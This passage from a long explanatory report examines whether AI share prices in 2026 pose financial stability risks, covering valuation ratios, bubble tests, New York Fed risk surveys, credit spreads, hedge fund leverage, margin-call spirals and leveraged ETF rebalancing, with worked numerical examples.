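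But higher bond yields could account for much of the fall in the excess yield since the 2010s. The Bank subtracts the same real bond yield from the earnings yield whether or not it includes the AI shares, so a rise in the bond yield lowers both results. Suppose the non-AI companies have a CAPE of 26, which is an earnings yield of 3.8%. Their excess yield would be 3.3% with a real bond yield of 0.5%, typical of the mid-2010s, and 1.4% with a real bond yield of 2.4%, even if share prices hadn't changed.

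Whatever its cause, the finding matters for financial stability because investors who sold AI shares in a panic would not find the other 470 companies cheap. Bargain-hunting elsewhere in the market would therefore be less likely to limit the losses.

### How forward ratios fell while prices stayed vulnerable

The forward P/E fell in 2026 because earnings forecasts rose faster than prices. Bilello's figures, in the 24/7 Wall St. article, show earnings estimates up 34% and prices up only 7% between the start of the year and early November, so the ratio fell by a fifth, from about 22 to 17.7. Most of the increase in estimates was a real change in expectations, but some was automatic, because a 12-month window that moves forward ten months takes in later and usually larger profits.

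24/7 Wall St. introduced them by saying that anyone who calls the market expensive is relying on out-of-date arithmetic. That is reasonable if the forecasts are right, but they could be wrong. Suppose the price is $100 at the start of the year and expected earnings are $4.50. By November, the price is $107 and expected earnings are $6.03. Analysts then decide that the increase in expected earnings was a mistake and return to $4.50.

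| What investors will pay per $1 of expected earnings | New price | Change from $107 |
|---|---|---|
| $22.20, the ratio at the start of the year | $100 | −7% |
| $17.70, the November ratio | $80 | −26% |
| $15.00 | $68 | −37% |

The first row is possible if investors expect profits to recover soon. Usually, however, a large disappointment also makes them more cautious about later years, so the ratio falls along with the forecast. A low forward P/E then gives little protection.

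Forecasts can also rise because of how companies account for the AI build-out. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips, on which the chip designer makes a profit of $60 billion. The designer books all of that profit in the year of the sale, while the cloud company spreads the cost over the chips' working life, say $20 billion a year for five years. If both companies are in the same index, its total profit rises by $40 billion in the first year, before the chips have earned anything from customers. If the cloud company buys no chips the next year, the designer has no such profit to book but the $20 billion charge continues, so the two companies' combined result goes from a $40 billion profit to a $20 billion loss. Revenue from AI users could make up the difference, but until it does, profits across the index depend partly on continued growth in spending.

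### The assumptions inside the forecasts

The Bank of England acknowledges that traditional ratios do not usually capture the strong long-term growth that investors expect from AI companies. Its July report therefore identifies three conditions that must be met for the forecasts to come true.

**Companies must build the capacity.** Besides chips, cooling equipment and electricity, building data centres requires silicon wafers, chemicals and lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. A shortage anywhere in the supply chain can delay a data centre and the revenue analysts expect from it. Shortages also raise prices, so a supplier's profits may rise while its customers fall behind schedule.

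**Finance must remain available.** Since 2025 the largest AI companies have needed more money for investment than their businesses generate. If lenders withdraw or charge much more, companies will have to build less, and the forecasts based on the larger plans will be wrong.

**Businesses and households must adopt AI, and pay for it.** The Bank links adoption to whether AI can do the work reliably, how much it costs to use, and whether there is enough computing capacity to serve everyone. Lower prices encourage adoption but bring in less revenue per user. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB lists competition from cheaper models and worries about financing among the things that could undermine earnings expectations.

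The Bank stresses that these conditions depend on one another. Suppose each has an 80% chance of holding. If they were independent, the chance of all three holding would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If they always held or failed together, it would be 80%. Dependence makes the forecasts more likely to be met, but it also means that a failure would probably involve all three conditions at once. Slow adoption would discourage lenders, and companies short of finance would build less capacity. The ECB gave a similar warning in its November review: "A shift in the AI narrative could trigger an abrupt market repricing" (quoted in Xinhua, *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics*, 2026).

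### Tests for bubbles

As well as using valuation ratios to measure how high prices are, economists can examine how prices rose. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (2015), by the econometricians Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, presents a test for explosive growth and applies it to the ratio of prices to dividends in the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010.

The idea comes from the behaviour of investors who knowingly overpay. They will do so only if they expect to sell at a still higher price, so the overpriced part of a share has to grow by at least the return that they require. It compounds, whereas a price that follows dividends has no reason to accelerate away from them. The test looks for this compounding with a regression:

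change in the ratio this month = a + b × (last month's ratio) + error

The ratio tends to return to an average if b is negative and wanders at random if b is zero. If b is positive, the ratio grows faster the higher it gets, which Phillips, Shi and Yu call explosive. With b at 0.02, for example, a gap between price and fundamentals would double in about three years.

A single regression over the whole history would miss most bubbles, because a boom followed by a crash looks like a ratio returning to its average. Phillips, Shi and Yu therefore run the regression many times for each month, using windows that end in that month but start at different dates. They take the strongest evidence of explosive growth from any window and compare it with a threshold calculated from simulated random data. A period counts as explosive if the evidence stays above the threshold for long enough.

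The method identified the booms before the crashes of 1929 and 1987, and it dated the start of the dot-com episode to November 1995. That was early enough to be useful to a committee, but an investor who sold then would have sold far too early. The S&P 500 was around 600 that month and never fell back to that level. Its lowest close in the crash, in October 2002, was about 777.

The choice of denominator would probably decide the test's result today. The S&P 500's price rose by much less than expected earnings in 2026, so the ratio of the two was falling and could hardly have been explosive. Testing semiconductor prices alone might well produce a different result. Explosive growth does not prove there is a bubble, because the price-to-dividend ratio can also accelerate when investors have good reason to keep raising their growth forecasts or when interest rates fall.

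Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You took a simpler approach in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), a reply to the economist Eugene Fama's argument that nobody can identify a bubble in advance. They looked for American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points, with a further condition on five-year returns. Of the 40 cases they found between 1926 and 2014, 21 were followed by a fall of at least 40% in the industry's shares within two years.

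Fama was right that average returns were not unusually low after a run-up, because the industries that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed. But the chance of a crash was much higher than usual, and it increased with the size of the run-up. It was about 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150 points. Even before a crash, selling at once was not always wise, because prices went on rising for about six months on average before they peaked.

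Semiconductor shares had probably met the conditions by the summer of 2026. The main American semiconductor index rose by 97% between January and late June, according to the Bank of England, while the S&P 500 gained about 10% between early December and late June. Based on past cases, that gives semiconductor shares a roughly even chance of falling 40% within two years. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 40 cases, several of which come from the same few booms.

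Greenwood, Shleifer and You also found that crashes were more likely after run-ups in which prices had accelerated, volatility had risen and companies had issued a lot of new shares. SpaceX carried out the largest initial public offering in history in 2026. In its November review, the ECB compared the AI boom with the dot-com bubble and warned that a wave of large offerings could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

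### The case that prices are justified

The best argument for today's prices is that AI companies have been delivering profits. In a typical bubble, prices rise faster than earnings, but in 2026 earnings forecasts rose faster than prices. The Bank of England attributes part of the rise in AI shares to good results that companies had already reported. It also says that AI models have improved faster than many experts expected. Investors had good reason to raise their growth estimates in response. The leading companies of 2026 are mostly very profitable, unlike many of the internet companies of 1999.

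CAPE also has a poor record of warning of market falls. It has been above its long-run average most of the time since the early 1990s, and an investor who stayed out of the market for that reason would have missed most of the gains. If AI permanently raises profits, a ten-year average of earnings that goes back to 2016 would understate what companies can now earn.

In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed that uncertainty about a company's growth rate raises the value of its shares. The reason can be seen in the formula P = D/(r − g), where P is the share price, D the dividend, r the required return and g the growth rate. If the dividend is $1, the required return is 7% and investors are sure that growth will be 4%, the share is worth $33.33. If they think 3% and 5% growth are equally likely, it is worth either $25 or $50, for an average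 of $37.50. That is 12.5% more for the same average growth rate, because an extra percentage point of growth raises the price by more than losing a point lowers it. Few technologies have had a wider range of plausible outcomes than AI, so this theory would predict high and volatile prices.

Much of this is persuasive, and it is a good reason not to call AI shares a bubble based on CAPE alone. The weakest step is the assumption that AI's success will bring profits to the companies investors now own. Competition may pass most of the benefit to users through lower prices. Investors can also predict the industry's growth correctly but misjudge nearly every company in it. If four companies are each valued as though they will win 40% of a market, their valuations together require 160% of it, and some shareholders will lose money however large the market becomes. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the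 Bank of England, made this point in October 2026 in the remark quoted in the title of Dina (2026), *‘Not everybody always wins’*. The following month he warned that investors may be paying for gains that come late or never arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026).

A financial stability committee does not need to settle whether share prices are too high, because a justified price can still fall sharply. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, $37.50 is the correct price for the share whose growth is uncertain. If growth then turns out to be 3%, the correct price falls by a third to $25, and investors who bought with borrowed money face the same demands from their lenders as they would if a bubble had burst.

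## Gauging investor sentiment

Valuation measures indicate how far AI share prices could fall, while investor sentiment affects how easily a fall could begin. For example, suppose two markets both trade at 18 times expected earnings. Most shareholders in the first intend to hold for decades, but many in the second think prices are too high and plan to sell at the first bad news. One disappointing set of results could do far more damage in the second market. In November 2025 the Fed warned that excessive optimism could threaten stability if economic conditions changed, American Banker reported.

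Central banks have to infer investors' plans from what investors tell them and what investors do with their money, and the two often conflict.

### Fear of missing out

The ECB's November 2025 review gave fear of missing out as one reason investors kept buying expensive shares. Professional fund managers can feel this fear because clients compare their results with an index. If AI companies make up half the index and rise 30% while everything else stays flat, the index gains 15%. A manager who avoided AI has gained nothing, and clients may leave long before any fall in AI shares. Fund managers may therefore own AI shares even if they believe them to be overpriced.

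Many investors apparently stay in the market even when they think shares are overpriced. In Bank of America's survey of fund managers in October 2025, 54% thought AI shares were in a bubble, yet the average manager held only 3.8% of the portfolio in cash. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found that hedge funds had invested heavily in technology shares during the dot-com boom, and that many cut their holdings in a company before its price collapsed. The funds seem to have known that prices were too high and planned to sell in time.

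Holding shares with the plan of selling before other investors do is unstable, because not everyone can sell first. It also means that asking investors whether prices are too high reveals little about when they will sell.

### The New York Fed's survey of salient risks

Twice a year, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey about 20 professionals at banks, investment funds, advisory firms and broker-dealers. According to the spring 2026 edition of the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, staff ask them to look 12 to 18 months ahead and name the shocks that, "if realized", would most harm the functioning of the US financial system.

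The question is about the damage a risk would do "if realized", so a contact who sees only a 5% chance of an AI crash may still name it. A result of 87% therefore doesn't mean that 87% of contacts expect a crash.

| Survey | Contacts | Contacts naming AI | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 22 | 2 | 9% | 1–29% |
| Autumn 2025 | 23 | 7 | 30% | 13–53% |
| Spring 2026 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 27–73% |
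| Autumn 2026 | 23 | 20 | 87% | 66–97% |

The 9% comes from the financial site Longport. WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), a note from an accountants' association, confirms the 30%. The two figures for 2026 come from International Business Times. The head counts are calculated from the percentages, as is the size of the autumn 2026 panel, because 23 is the only number below 46 that fits the published shares for all five leading risks.

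With panels this small, one person's answer changes the result by four or five percentage points. The confidence intervals show that each round would reveal little about a large pool of similar professionals, even if the New York Fed had drawn its contacts from that pool at random.

Under the same assumption, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability of each change if opinion in the wider pool had stayed the same. Two random panels would have differed by at least as much as the spring and autumn 2025 panels about 13% of the time. The figure is 23% for the next increase, from 30% to 50%, and 2% for the latest, from 50% to 87%. Neither of the first two increases was good evidence of a change in opinion on its own. Over the whole period, though, the count rose from 2 of 22 to 20 of 23, and the probability of a difference that large arising by chance is less than one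 in a million.

But the New York Fed picks its contacts by hand. If many of the same people answer every time, the changes contain less noise than these figures imply. If the staff sought out more specialists in data-centre finance as the subject grew, the share naming AI could have risen without anyone changing their mind. The contacts also read the same news and talk to one another, so 23 answers provide less information than 23 independent opinions would.

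### Why 87% overstates the change in opinion about AI

Every one of the five leading risks in autumn 2026 drew more mentions than it had in the spring.

| Risk | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% | 87% |
| Fall in the price of risky assets | 35% | 52% |
| Higher long-term interest rates | 20% | 48% |
| Cyberattacks | 20% | 43% |
| Sustainability of government debt | 30% | 43% |

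Contacts mentioned these five risks 31 times in the spring and 63 times in the autumn. AI accounted for 32% of the mentions both times (10 of 31 and 20 of 63), so mentions of the other four together grew about as fast. One likely reason for the overall rise is that by the autumn contacts were paying less attention to the war with Iran and the threat of an oil shock, the two risks they had named most in the spring. Nearly every contact named AI in the autumn, so its count could not have risen much further.

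The concerns grouped under "AI" have also changed. The autumn 2025 edition of the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* reports that contacts mainly feared a turn in sentiment would bring down share prices. They thought large enough losses could then weaken the labour market. By spring 2026 they had added debt-funded investment and the possibility that AI itself would eliminate jobs. Newpost's *Έρευνα Fed* (2026) reports that the autumn 2026 answers covered share valuations, complex financing and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity concerns included both attacks by hostile states and harm caused by advanced models.

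A contact who worries only about hacking thus counts towards the 87%, while someone who fears a crash in AI shares may have named a fall in risky assets instead. In the spring, many contacts who gave that answer said doubts about AI valuations could trigger such a fall. So the share who fear an AI-led market fall could be higher or lower than 87%.

The ranking changes quickly as well. In the autumn 2024 round, persistent inflation fell from first place to fifth within six months and US government debt came top, according to investingLive's *The Fed's twice yearly Financial Stability Report highlights*. Policy uncertainty led the list in 2025, and geopolitics and oil led it in spring 2026. The contacts seem to follow the news. The autumn 2026 answers were soon out of date too, because the New York Fed collected them before the latest turmoil at Nvidia, as 信報's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* points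 out.

### Market intelligence and larger surveys

The survey is a published part of what central banks call market intelligence, the regular confidential talks their staff hold with traders, lenders and fund managers. Staff can learn things from these talks that no statistic covers in time, such as which funds are trying to sell, whether lenders have started asking for more collateral, or how hard it was to find buyers for a data-centre bond.

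The contacts have money at stake, however. A trader who has bet against AI shares has a reason to sound alarmed, while a bank about to sell AI bonds has a reason to sound calm. Staff can compare accounts from both sides of a trade, but outsiders can't check the result because staff keep the conversations confidential so that people will talk.

Larger investor surveys avoid the problem of tiny samples. The American Association of Individual Investors has asked its members every week since 1987 whether they expect shares to rise or fall over the next six months. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six sources of American investors' expectations between 1963 and 2011. Investors were most optimistic after prices had risen, and returns after periods of high optimism tended to be poor. High optimism in a survey is therefore a weak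 sign of poor future returns, though much of it reflects the past year's prices.

### Fund flows and new share offerings

Fund flows show what investors do with their savings. Andrea Frazzini and Owen Lamont found in *Dumb Money* (2008) that American households tended to move money into mutual funds whose stocks later did badly. The flows reflected enthusiasm that had already pushed prices too high.

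Fund flows are easy to over-interpret. Every buyer of a share needs a seller, so a report that money is "flowing into AI shares" can only mean that a certain group is buying. Flows into index funds are an especially poor guide to sentiment because pension contributions arrive every month, regardless of what savers think of AI. Sentiment can also recover quickly after markets fall. By the autumn of 2025, demand for riskier assets had returned after that year's earlier market falls, according to *Fed releases semi-annual report detailing the state and vulnerabilities of the U.S* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

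New share offerings reveal the views of both buyers and sellers. In 1999 shares in newly listed American companies rose about 70% on average on their first day of trading, which showed how badly investors wanted them. The sellers' decisions may be more informative, since sellers know the business and prefer to sell when the price is high. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler found in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000) that when American companies raised an unusually large part of their new money by selling shares rather than borrowing, the stock market tended to do badly the following year.

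That pattern may fit AI less well. An AI laboratory needs enormous sums for computing power, so its owners might sell shares even if they thought the price was too low. A few giant offerings are also too small a sample to be reliable.

### Option prices

Options let investors insure against a fall in share prices, and the cost of that insurance reflects how much they expect prices to move. The best-known measure, the VIX, uses S&P 500 option prices to estimate the index's volatility over the next 30 days, expressed as an annual rate. A VIX of 16 implies a typical monthly move of about 16/√12, or 4.6%.

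An option's price reflects both how likely investors think an outcome is and how much they fear it. Suppose a contract that pays $100 if the market falls by 20% within a year costs $10. The buyer may think the chance of such a fall is 10%, or may think it is 5% and pay the same $10, twice the expected payout, because the money would arrive when everything else in the portfolio was losing value.

The VIX can also hide a great deal of movement in individual shares. For an index with many members of similar size,

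index volatility ≈ σ × √ρ

where σ is the volatility of a typical share and ρ is the average correlation between shares. If σ is 40% and ρ is 0.16, the index has a volatility of only 16%, because the winners and losers largely cancel out. If bad news about AI made the shares move together and raised ρ to 0.64, index volatility would double to 32% even though no single share had become more volatile. A low VIX can therefore depend on investors continuing to disagree about which AI companies will win.

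### Narrow credit spreads

The credit spread, the extra yield that a company's bond pays over a government bond of the same maturity, is the hardest of these measures to interpret. Roughly,

credit spread = chance of default × share of the money lost in a default + compensation for bearing risk

Narrow credit spreads may mean that companies are safe or that lenders have stopped worrying, and a committee can't tell which from the spread alone. If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default and the true chance of default is 0.5% a year, their expected losses are 0.3% a year. A spread of 1% then leaves them 0.7% for bearing the risk. If the true chance is 1.5%, expected losses are 0.9% and the same spread leaves them only 0.1%.

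In *Credit Spreads and Business Cycle Fluctuations* (2012), Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek estimate how much of each bond's spread is explained by the company's default risk and call the average remainder the excess bond premium. When this premium is low, lenders are accepting little compensation for the risk they take. The premium is only as accurate as the estimate of default risk, which may be too low for a company with large obligations outside its accounts.

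Credit markets stayed calm in 2026 while the New York Fed's contacts grew more worried. Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that corporate bond spreads were low by historical standards in the spring. According to 樊, spreads were still below their long-run median in November, with little change for investment-grade bonds and a slight widening for riskier ones.

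These facts are compatible because most corporate bonds have little to do with AI, and the largest technology companies earn enough to justify narrow spreads on much of their debt. The contacts were also naming the shocks that would do the most harm, while a bond's price depends on how likely that harm is. Still, some contacts distrust market prices, even though their own firms help set them. In autumn 2025 they told the New York Fed that market indicators might not reflect geopolitical risks. Those indicators could also fail to reflect the risks from AI.

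### Text-based indices

Economists also measure sentiment by counting positive and negative words in news articles, company calls or social media posts. Paul Tetlock's *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007) did this for a daily *Wall Street Journal* column on the stock market from 1984 to 1999. Unusually pessimistic columns preceded falls in share prices, but most of the effect reversed within a few days, so the column contained little lasting information about what companies were worth.

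Sentiment measures that count positive and negative words depend on the dictionary used to classify them. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found in 2011 that almost three-quarters of the "negative" words that a standard dictionary identified in company filings, such as "tax" and "liability", were not negative in a financial context. Counting articles about an "AI bubble" can mislead in a similar way, because many of those articles argue that there isn't one. Language models can reduce such errors by classifying whole passages in context, but a measure based on newspapers can still rise too late, because they write most about bubbles after prices have begun to fall.

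### Whether sentiment measures predict falls

The evidence that sentiment measures predict returns is stronger for slow-moving measures than for daily ones, and for some companies than for others. In *Investor Sentiment and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2006), Baker and Wurgler combined six indicators, including the number of new share offerings and their first-day gains. After periods of high sentiment, shares in young, unprofitable and volatile companies did worse than other shares. This finding applies more to a newly listed AI laboratory than to Microsoft, whose existing profits limit how much investors can disagree about its value.

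Credit markets seem to be the more useful guide to the wider economy. *Credit-Market Sentiment and the Business Cycle* (López-Salido, Stein and Zakrajšek, 2017) finds that in the United States from 1929 to 2015, when credit spreads were narrow and risky companies could borrow easily, spreads tended to widen and growth to slow about two years later. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) finds that, in 60 countries over about two centuries, long periods of unusually low stock market volatility made banking crises more likely. Low volatility appears to encourage borrowing, including by the leveraged funds that would have to sell if prices fell.

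On this evidence, the narrow spreads of 2026 are a reason for some concern. They do not help with timing, because a two-year lag is longer than the New York Fed's 12 to 18 months, and many booms lasted longer than the averages. The VIX responds much faster, but often too late to be a warning. It was about 10 in January 2007, when American mortgage lenders were already failing, and did not pass 80 until the autumn of 2008.

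## Measuring borrowing by hedge funds and other investors in AI shares

Investors can borrow heavily against AI shares even when the AI companies have no debt. This borrowing affects how much forced selling follows a fall in prices, so central banks track it separately from corporate debt. In July 2026 the Bank of England reported that the use of leverage in equity markets had increased substantially since December. This borrowing is hard to measure because investors can borrow in at least five ways, each of which leaves a different record.

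### How investors borrow to hold shares

Hedge funds are private investment funds that can bet against shares as well as buy them. They borrow mostly from prime brokers, which are divisions of large banks. A prime broker lends a fund cash to buy shares and holds the shares as collateral. It also lends shares to funds that want to sell them short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The loan is always smaller than the value of the collateral, and the difference, called margin, is the fund's own money.

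Individuals can get a similar margin loan from a stockbroker. In the United States they can usually borrow up to half the purchase price, and the broker must ask for more money if the investor's own stake falls below a quarter of the shares' value. Someone who buys $100 of shares with a $50 loan reaches that limit when the shares are worth $66.67, a fall of one third.

In a total return swap, a bank pays a fund any gains on a set of shares, and the fund pays the bank any losses plus a charge similar to interest. A fund that puts up $20 million of collateral for a swap on $100 million of shares has the same exposure as if it had borrowed $80 million to buy them, but neither the shares nor a loan appears on its balance sheet.

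Call options, which give the right to buy a share at a fixed price, also give investors a large exposure for a small payment. If a $5 option gains or loses 50 cents when a $100 share moves by $1, its buyer has the same exposure as someone who owns $50 of shares. The buyer can lose only the $5 and never faces a margin call. But the dealer who sold the option typically holds half a share as a hedge and sells part of it if the price drops, because the option then responds less to further moves.

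Leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs) borrow or use swaps on behalf of their investors. They trade like ordinary shares and are designed to deliver a multiple of an index's daily return, usually two or three times. The Bank of England's market contacts say the main holders are individuals.

| Method | Main public or supervisory record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prime brokerage | Form PF; supervisors' data from the lending banks | Smaller funds; a fund's loans from other banks |
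| Margin loans | Monthly totals from FINRA, the US brokers' regulator | Which shares the borrowers own |
| Total return swaps | Form PF; regulators' databases of derivatives trades | Investors who do not file Form PF |
| Options | Exchange data on trading and open contracts | Whether the buyer is speculating or insuring |
| Leveraged ETFs | Daily figures from the funds | Whether their investors have borrowed as well |

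Advisers to private funds report the funds' assets, borrowing and derivatives to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on Form PF, a confidential filing. The Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, publishes the totals. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) notes that these totals include only "qualifying" hedge funds, which have generally been those with at least $500 million of investors' money.

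### Gross and net leverage

A hedge fund that bets on some shares (long positions) and against others (short positions) has two kinds of leverage. Gross leverage is the total value of both sets of positions divided by the fund's capital. Net leverage is the value of the long positions minus the value of the short positions, divided by the fund's capital.

Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital, owns $250 million of chip shares and has sold short $150 million of software shares. Its gross leverage is (250 + 150)/100, or 4. Its net leverage is (250 − 150)/100, or 1, so on that measure it looks no riskier than an investor with no debt.

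| Price changes | Chip shares, $ million | Software short, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall 10% | −25 | +15 | −10 |
| Chips fall 10%, software is unchanged | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| Chips fall 10%, software rises 5% | −25 | −7.5 | −32.5 |

Net leverage predicts the loss accurately only in the top row. The bottom row is plausible for AI because software shares might rise on bad news about the technology. The fund would then have $67.5 million of capital and $382.5 million of positions. To return to gross leverage of 4, it would have to close $112.5 million of those positions by selling chip shares and buying back software shares. These trades would deepen the losses of any fund with the same positions. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) describes a similar episode, in which funds with balanced long and short positions lost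 heavily over a few days while the market as a whole barely moved.

Gross figures can make hedge funds look more dangerous than they are. *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks* (Peck, 2026) cites figures for early 2026 from the IMF's October study. Hedge funds held $12.6 trillion of assets, about $7.7 trillion of it borrowed, and their total exposure, including the face value of derivatives, was $42.2 trillion. Investors' capital was therefore about $4.9 trillion, which puts leverage at 2.6 on assets alone and 8.6 with derivatives included. But many of the derivatives offset one another, and much of the total exposure is not to shares. The IMF counted more than $18 trillion of exposure to government bonds and interest-rate derivatives in 2025.

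### The readings for 2026

| Date | Institution | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Federal Reserve | Hedge fund leverage reached a record earlier in the year |
| May 2026 | Federal Reserve | Near all-time highs and concentrated in a few large funds |
| July 2026 | Bank of England | Hedge funds' equity prime brokerage balances at a record, up about 40% in a year |
| 13 November 2026 | Federal Reserve | Highest since the data began in 2013 |
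| 23 November 2026 | Goldman Sachs | Lowest in five years |
| 26 November 2026 | Bank of England | Still elevated by historical standards |

Bloomberg's *Fed Says Vulnerabilities Tied to Financial Leverage ‘Notable’* (2025) reports the reading for November 2025, and 樊 reports the one for a year later. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff* includes Goldman's estimate.

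A record high and a five-year low within ten days can both be correct, because the Fed's figures are old. According to a note in the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, the hedge fund data in the May 2026 report ended in the third quarter of 2025. With the same delay, the November data would have ended in March 2026, before AI shares fell in July and again in the autumn. Goldman's traders see positions every day, but only those of their own clients, most of whom trade shares. The Fed's measure covers every strategy, including bond trades that a fall in AI shares might not affect. For a committee meeting in late November, Goldman's figure was probably the better guide to the risk of further forced selling in shares, and the Fed's to how borrowing had built up over several years.

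The 40% rise in prime brokerage balances is also hard to interpret, because balances grow in a rising market even if funds keep the same leverage. A fund with $200 of shares and $100 of debt has $100 of equity and leverage of 2. If its shares gain 20%, its equity rises to $140 and its leverage falls to about 1.7. To return to 2, it borrows another $40 to buy more shares, which raises its debt by 40%. Record balances could therefore reflect higher prices alone. The Bank of England nevertheless judged that leverage itself had risen, and its market contacts reported that hedge funds had concentrated their positions in sectors such as semiconductors.

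### How a forced sale spreads

Suppose a fund buys $10 billion of chip shares with $4 billion of its own money and $6 billion borrowed from a prime broker. The broker requires the fund's equity to be at least 30% of the shares' value.

1. **Prices fall.** Chip shares lose 20%. The holding is worth $8 billion and the fund's equity is $2 billion, or 25%.
2. **The broker makes a margin call.** Equity must be at least $2.4 billion, so the broker asks for $400 million in cash, often by the next day.
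3. **The fund sells.** If it has no spare cash, it must shrink the holding until $2 billion is 30% of it. That means cutting the holding to $6.67 billion by selling $1.33 billion of shares, more than three times the amount of the margin call.
4. **Prices fall further.** If the sale pushes the price down by 5%, the fund loses another $333 million on the shares it has left. Its equity is again too low, and it has to sell a further $780 million.
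5. **The prime broker loses money.** After the second sale the fund owes $3.89 billion against shares worth $5.56 billion. If it can't meet another call, the broker seizes the shares and sells them. A 35% drop before the broker finishes would leave it about $280 million short.
6. **The selling reaches government bonds.** The fund may sell bonds as well as shares to raise cash. A broker that has lost money may also demand more margin from its other clients, including those who hold bonds with borrowed money.

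Whether steps 3 and 4 die out depends on a simple product. If each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by a fraction k, and funds with a maximum leverage of L hold H billion dollars of the shares, then

next fall = k × (L − 1) × H × previous fall

In the example, k is 0.0375, L is 3.33 and H is 6.67, so the multiplier is 0.58 and each fall is smaller than the one before. If a second fund had an identical position, H would double and the multiplier would rise to 1.17. Each fall would then be larger than the last until the holdings had shrunk or other buyers had stepped in. Lenders can add to the selling by raising margins when prices become volatile. If the broker in the example raised its requirement from 30% to 40% after step 3, the fund would have to sell $1.67 billion more even if the price did not change.

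The IMF found evidence of this crowding effect in data on more than 25,000 hedge funds. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds* that the shares most exposed to crowded positions fell about four percentage points further in periods of stress than the least exposed ones. Their volatility was about ten percentage points higher. These differences were larger where the funds had also borrowed heavily. Hedge funds may be drawn to volatile shares in the first place, so crowding probably explains only part of the differences.

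By July 2026, the AI fund Situational Awareness had gathered well over $20 billion in assets and borrowed from banks to enlarge its bets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had founded it about two years earlier. Shares in two of its holdings, the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, fell sharply that month. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how the fund came under pressure to raise cash for margin calls. It sold the debt-financed part of its listed portfolio to Citadel, the investment firm run by Ken Griffin.

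Shares in the portfolio rose after the news, because one buyer had taken a block that the market would otherwise have had to absorb. Citadel paid less than the market price, according to Peck, and Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) reports that the firm later closed the positions at a profit. The sale stopped the spiral at step 3, but it depended on a buyer that had billions of dollars available and wanted the shares. Finding one is less likely when many funds are selling at once.

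The last step has happened before, though the original losses were in bonds. In early 2020 hedge funds sold an estimated $172 billion of US Treasuries as they unwound leveraged trades. That contributed to a jump in yields, and the Federal Reserve responded by buying bonds on a huge scale. Hedge funds' share of the Treasury market grew from about 4% in 2022 to 9% in 2025. According to the Bank of England's contacts, selling by hedge funds also contributed to the rise in French government bond yields in the autumn of 2026, with little effect on gilts.

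### The daily trade of a leveraged fund

A leveraged ETF promises to deliver a fixed multiple of its index's return each day. To do so, it has to buy after the index rises and sell after it falls, in amounts set by that promise, whatever its manager thinks of the shares.

Suppose the fund has net assets A and a target multiple L, so it starts the day with exposure of L × A. The index then returns r.

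- The exposure becomes LA(1 + r).
- The fund gains L × r on its assets, which become A(1 + Lr).
- To deliver the same multiple tomorrow, it needs an exposure of LA(1 + Lr).

The trade is the difference between the exposure it needs and the exposure it has:

LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = L(L − 1) × A × r

A fund with $100 million of assets and a multiple of 2 has $200 million of exposure. A 5% fall leaves it with $190 million of exposure and $90 million of assets. It now needs $180 million of exposure, so it sells $10 million. The formula gives the same answer: 2 × 1 × 100 × (−0.05) = −10.

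| Fund's daily target | L(L − 1) | Trade after a 5% fall, per $100 million of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the index | 2 | Sells $10 million |
| Three times the index | 6 | Sells $30 million |
| The opposite of the index | 2 | Sells $10 million |
| Twice the opposite | 6 | Sells $30 million |

Funds that bet against the index also sell when it falls, because their assets have grown and they need a larger short position. Their trades therefore add to those of bullish funds.

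The Bank of England put holdings of leveraged equity ETFs in the United States at around $200 billion, compared with about $15 trillion in ordinary ones. If all the leveraged funds had a multiple of 2, a 5% fall would lead them to sell $20 billion of shares. With a multiple of 3, they would sell $60 billion. These sales are small compared with the Federal Reserve's estimate of about $83 trillion for all American listed shares, but the funds would have to find buyers within a day, usually near the close. The sales would also be much larger relative to trading in a few chip companies than to trading in the whole market, and recent growth has been strongest in leveraged funds that hold AI shares.

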